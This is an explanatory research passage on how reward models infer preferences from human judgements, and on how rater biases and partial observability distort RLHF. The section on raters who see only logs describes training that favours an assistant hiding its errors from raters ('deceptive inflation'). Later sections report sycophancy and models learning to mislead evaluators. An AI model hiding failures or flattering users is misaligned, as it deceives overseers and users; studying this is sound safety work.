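### What agreement with human judges proves

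A model that matches human judgements across many situations has probably captured some of the assumptions people use. This is useful because, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued, we cannot derive those assumptions from behaviour and simplicity alone. The assumptions may still be wrong, even if many people share them.

Evans and colleagues rely on people being good at inferring preferences "when the domain is simple and familiar from everyday experience". This is plausible for an everyday activity such as walking to lunch. But they list finding an alternative to human judgement as a priority for future work, because machines will have to help where human values are more complicated and choices may be far from optimal.

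Baker and colleagues made a similar point in 2017. People may plan efficiently when they walk to get food, so judges who expect efficiency will often be right. But judges may carry the same expectation into situations where people plan badly. A model that assumes rational behaviour could then describe the judges accurately but the person they are judging poorly.

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked language models from 2024 to predict which of two gambles people would choose, in 9,831 problems that people had already answered. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated 0.94 with the choice that pays more on average. People's real choices correlated only 0.48 with that choice, so the model greatly overestimated how rational people were.

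Liu and colleagues then gave the models 47 choices between sets of objects and asked them to infer what the chooser liked. GPT-4o's answers correlated at 0.97 with those of human judges. Liu and colleagues conclude that people and language models both assume that others choose rationally. If so, human judges who checked the model's inferences would miss the error. The evidence is indirect, because the gambles and the sets of objects are different tasks, and the object task has no independent record of what the choosers liked. The inferences about objects could be right even though the predictions about gambles were wrong.

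The study by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gives another reason to distinguish agreement from accuracy. They tested their observers on computer-generated paths with known goals. Some of the paths were optimal, and some were produced by the bounded planner itself. The table shows how often each observer ranked the true goal first after a quarter, half and three quarters of the path.

| Task | Bounded-planner observer | Boltzmann observer |
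|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 53%, 56%, 67% | 42%, 44%, 86% |
| Maze with gems (3 goals) | 74%, 74%, 74% | 44%, 60%, 80% |
| Lettered blocks (5 goals) | 78%, 84%, 91% | 73%, 80%, 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers (20 goals) | 65%, 87%, 87% | 94%, 100%, 100% |

The bounded planner was usually better early on, but by the three-quarter point the Boltzmann observer was more often right in every task, even the maze, where the bounded planner's judgements were much more like people's. The Boltzmann observer had an unrealistic advantage, because it received the paths in advance to help it decide which states to plan for. A version without this help did far worse in three of the four tasks, mostly because there were too many states to plan for.

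The judges' own accuracy is harder to assess. Alanqary and colleagues paid judges according to the probability they gave to the true goal, but the researchers had designed the paths to illustrate particular mistakes. A judge who recognised the red gem as the goal had identified what the researchers intended, but a real person who opened that door might have wanted something else. Most of the studies also compare their models with average judgements, which can conceal disagreement. An average of 54 per cent for the café could come from 50 uncertain judges or from two groups that were sure of opposite answers.

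A better test would give real people a goal and score both the human judges and the algorithm on whether they identify it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did this for the algorithm. Five people each produced 30 paths, and three-quarters of the way through a path, the bounded-planner observer had identified the right goal 79 per cent of the time in the maze and 73 per cent with the blocks. Guessing would have been right 33 and 20 per cent of the time. The researchers report no scores for human judges or a Boltzmann observer on the same paths, so the result doesn't show whether imitating human judgement made the algorithm more accurate.

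## False beliefs and biases in human feedback on language models

Developers of language models also infer rewards from human choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they think is better. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict their picks by giving each response a score, and developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. If raters are consistently wrong about the responses they compare, the reward model learns to give high scores to whatever they mistakenly preferred.

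### The Boltzmann model with two options

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. The probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is

P(A ≻ B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(βr(A)) gives

P(A ≻ B) = exp(βr(A)) / (exp(βr(A)) + exp(βr(B)))

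This is the Boltzmann model with two actions and the reward of a finished response in place of Q. Developers usually set β to 1 and fit the scores by maximum likelihood, which means minimising the sum of −log σ(β(r(chosen) − r(rejected))) over all comparisons.

A rater who compares finished responses can still be wrong about what the model did, even though they don't have to predict what an action will do. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early case in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes stopped in front of the ball, and evaluators who watched a video thought it had succeeded and gave it positive feedback.

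### How a shared bias becomes a reward

Suppose response A corrects a user's mistake, response B confidently agrees with it, and A is 2 points better. Raters have a β of 1, but they react to B's confident tone as if it were worth 3 points. They then choose A with a probability of σ(2 − 3) ≈ 27 per cent, and the reward model scores B 1 point higher than A. As with the shoppers who had read the old notice, more comparisons only make this wrong estimate more certain.

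Checking whether raters agree with one another doesn't reveal a bias they share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under the same conditions can share a bias, because the conditions may push all their judgements in the same direction.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such a bias leads a model to agree with users' false beliefs. For each prompt, they average the log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one over pairs of responses. If the Bradley-Terry formula can represent the raters' choices, the reward model scores agreeing responses higher on average than correcting ones exactly when the average log-odds are positive.

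Corrections can have a higher average reward than agreement even when raters prefer agreement most of the time. Suppose a model has one agreeing response and ten equally common corrections. Raters choose the agreeing response 60 per cent of the time against nine of the corrections, but only 1 per cent of the time against the tenth, which is excellent. The average log-odds of choosing agreement are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09, so the corrections have the higher average reward.

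Further training can greatly amplify a slight bias. In the idealised form that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(κr), where r is the response's reward and κ is the strength of the optimisation, then rescales the probabilities. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20 per cent of the time, and raters choose the agreeing response in 60 per cent of comparisons. After training, the model would agree 65 per cent of the time at κ = 5 and 94 per cent at κ = 10.

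Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour responses that agree with the user. Raters may find agreement more supportive even when they know the user is wrong, or they may share the user's misconception and think the agreeing response is correct. In the second case, the reward model treats a false belief as a preference. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that this kind of bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses.

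### Raters who see only part of what happened

An assistant that uses software tools does much of its work out of sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who sees an observation o, such as a log file, instead of the full sequence of events s. The rater has a belief B(s|o) about what happened and judges the log by its expected return:

Ḡ(o) = Σₛ B(s|o) G(s)

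P(o ≻ o′) = σ(β(Ḡ(o) − Ḡ(o′)))

Here G(s) is the true return, the total reward of the sequence. Standard RLHF assumes the rater saw everything, so it treats Ḡ as the true return and trains the assistant to produce logs that look good.

Lang and colleagues prove a result for cases where each sequence of events always produces the same log. If the policy that looks best is not the best, and the best policy does not look best, the best-looking policy has at least one of two faults compared with the best one:

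- Deceptive inflation: raters overestimate it by more on average, and it looks better.
- Overjustification: raters underestimate it by less on average, but its true return is lower.

In their example, an assistant has installed graphics drivers, which is worth 1 point, and can now try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages so that a failure doesn't appear in the log, but a hidden failure subtracts 6 points instead of 5. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the rater thinks the assistant either stopped after the drivers, for a total of 1 point, or hid a failure, for a total of −5.

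If a rater considers these equally likely, they value the log at −2. An openly reported failure has a total of −4, so hiding it raises the rater's estimate by 2 points but lowers the actual total by 1. The table gives the average return of each policy in two situations.

| Policy | 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion: true return | Return as it looks to the rater | 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion: true return | Return as it looks to the rater |
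|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When success is fairly likely and the rater is only moderately suspicious, training favours deceptive inflation, in which the assistant hides errors. The rater's suspicion would have to exceed five in six to prevent this. When success is unlikely, the assistant should stop after the drivers, but a very suspicious rater takes the silence for a hidden failure. Training then favours overjustification, in which the assistant openly makes an attempt that will probably fail, because doing so shows that it has hidden nothing.

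Raters would judge the assistant correctly on average if they knew exactly how it behaved and reasoned perfectly, a case Lang and colleagues call unrealistic. They also point out that direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same two problems.

### When knowing the rater's beliefs is enough

An observer who knows B can look for returns that explain the rater's comparisons, given what the rater believed. Lang and colleagues prove that this determines G up to a constant and an "ambiguity", the set of all changes to G that some reward function could produce and that average to zero under the rater's beliefs for every possible log.

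In the CUDA example, the reward remains partly ambiguous because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors. If the rater thinks these two cases are equally likely, the comparisons determine only that their average reward is 10. A reward of 20 for success with errors suppressed and 0 for success without suppression fits every comparison equally well, and an assistant trained on that reward would suppress errors.

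In another example, the observer can resolve the ambiguity. The assistant can install the NumPy package quietly, which leaves the same log as not trying. But the observer can work out from the other logs all the rewards that make up the value of not trying, and so can calculate the value of a quiet success. If the rater gives quiet success and not trying a 50 per cent chance each, and values the log 2.5 points above not trying, a quiet success must be worth 5 points more than not trying.

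Lang and colleagues tested standard RLHF and the belief-aware method in four simulated settings, giving the belief-aware method the rater's exact beliefs. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the belief-aware method found it three times. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, because ambiguity remained in that setting.

They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. The bound on this second error is proportional to the size of the true returns, so a slight mistake about the rater's beliefs can still matter when the stakes are very high, as it did for the cyclist's short cut.

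### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security flaw, because no rater has a probability for every sequence of events that could have produced a log. The true return is the sum of the features that are present, each multiplied by its reward, and the rater's score is the same sum over the features the rater believes are present.

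They prove that the scores determine the true return if the real features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the features the rater has perceived in the examples. This can hold even if the rater misperceives some examples. Suppose valid code earns 4 points and a security flaw subtracts 10. A rater misses the flaw in one valid program and gives it 4, but notices the same flaw in another and gives it −6. An observer who knows which flaw the rater missed correctly infers a deduction of 10 points, while one who assumes the rater saw both flaws fits the average score of −1 and infers a deduction of only 5.

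If the rater had never noticed a flaw, the scores would contain no information about how bad flaws are. Even a reward function that favours flaws would fit the scores. More feedback of the same kind would not help, but one example with an obvious flaw would.

This approach requires a record of what each rater believed. Asking raters directly, as Manski proposed for economics, would provide some of it. Lang and Forré suggest building a model of raters' beliefs from the internal representations of a large AI model. They prove that the belief model can be inexact, but it has to be able to represent every combination of true returns and scores that the correct model allows, and its ambiguity has to be zero. Meeting the first requirement can make the second harder to meet, because a model that can represent more combinations has at least as much ambiguity. In one of their examples, a general model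 of a rater's beliefs about a hand pressing a button left some ambiguity, which disappeared when they assumed that rotating or mirroring the scene did not change its value. They have not tested the proposal in experiments.

### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

It takes less knowledge to identify comparisons that are probably biased and trust them less. Horter and colleagues do this by setting β separately for each comparison, whereas Ghosal and colleagues fitted one value to each type of feedback. The formula is

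βᵢ = σ(k(θ − Dᵢ))

where Dᵢ is another language model's estimate of the probability that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. In the main experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.4. An estimate of 0.3 therefore gives a β of 0.95, while an estimate of 0.5 gives 0.05, so the method works almost like a filter.

Horter and colleagues used two existing sets of questions that tend to trigger biases. One has 205 questions covering eight biases, including the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. The other has about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. The researchers paired a correct answer with a biased one for each question, without using human raters. They tried other ratios of biased to correct labels besides the three-to-one mixture described earlier. The table gives the accuracy of the trained models on the larger set.

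| Biased labels for each correct label | Accuracy with β fixed at 1 | Accuracy with β set for each comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

On the smaller set, with three biased labels for each correct one, accuracy was 49 per cent with the new method and about 10 per cent with a fixed β. The new method also beat the untrained model by 8 points, but with only 21 test questions this difference could be due to chance.

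A short calculation shows what lowering β can achieve. Let Δ be the reward of the correct answer minus that of the biased one, for a question with c correct labels and b biased ones. If the correct labels have β_c and the biased ones β_b, the reward model minimises

−c log σ(β_cΔ) − b log σ(−β_bΔ)

The slope of this loss at Δ = 0 is (bβ_b − cβ_c)/2. The loss is convex, so the best Δ is positive only if cβ_c is greater than bβ_b. With three biased labels for each correct one, β_c must be more than three times β_b for the best Δ to be positive.

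The method lets a minority of correct labels outweigh a biased majority, so it needs some correct labels and a way to recognise them. Lowering β equally for all the labels on a question cannot change which answer they favour overall. In a test by Horter and colleagues, accuracy on the smaller set was 55 per cent when β depended on the chosen answer, but 9 per cent when it depended only on how likely the question was to trigger a bias.

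If every comparison of a certain kind is biased, lowering β can make the inferred reward worse. The misinformed shoppers' choices imply that β times the gap between the shops is −1.4. An observer who assumes β = 2 infers a gap of −0.7, but one who assumes β = 0.2 because they suspect a bias infers a gap of −7. With little data, a low β keeps the observer close to the prior, but with plenty of data it only changes the size of the mistake.

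To correct the direction of a bias, the observer has to know what the bias is. In the earlier example, an observer who knew that raters overvalued a confident tone by 3 points could add 3 to the inferred gap of −1 to recover the true gap of 2. A negative β would reverse a label, but Horter and colleagues' formula keeps β between 0 and 1.

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting for the bias towards agreement by subtracting a penalty from the reward of responses that agree with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common. For the raters who choose agreement 60 per cent of the time, this penalty is 0.41 points, which keeps the model's rate of agreement at its original 20 per cent. The correction cannot lower the rate below that, and it needs a reliable way to detect agreement. They analyse this penalty only theoretically, but they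 cite earlier experiments in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

### What real raters get wrong

The clearest evidence about real raters comes from tasks with a known answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that human evaluators' error rate in judging a model's answers rose after RLHF, from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent on question answering and from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent on programming. In particular, they accepted wrong answers as correct much more often. A test of raters before training can therefore overstate how reliable they will be afterwards, because training changes the answers they see.

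Ordinary preference data has no correct answers to check against, so a bias is hard to distinguish from a taste. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding that always choosing the longer response matches 57.1 per cent of human choices in Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, and 57.7 per cent in PRISM, a set of rated conversations. But longer answers may often be better. The paper also cites experiments in which correcting for length made reward models worse at predicting human preferences overall and more than doubled their failures on prompts where raters wanted a longer response. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds only a modest length bias in human choices, and little influence from length, sentiment or politeness individually.

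Sharma and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence of a bias towards agreement. They found that raters in existing human preference data were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

Tests of reward models are less direct evidence about raters. Shapira and colleagues took many prompts containing a user's mistake and, for each one, used public reward models to score 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. For about 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. Selecting the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as their theory predicts. However, a reward model can exaggerate the biases in its data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) finds that models of human preference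 overvalue length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness compared with people's own judgements.

Repeated ratings can reveal errors even when the correct rating is unknown. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one PRISM rater had scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, one rater scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and an equivalent request in different words at 0.

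In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that were 13 points lower on average, on a scale of 0 to 100. The Boltzmann model could treat such inconsistency as noise if it were not linked to lower scores. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of the prompts. Some of the difference in scores may be an artefact, since a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. There is no independent measure of harm to show which raters were right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting the ratings would produce a better reward model.
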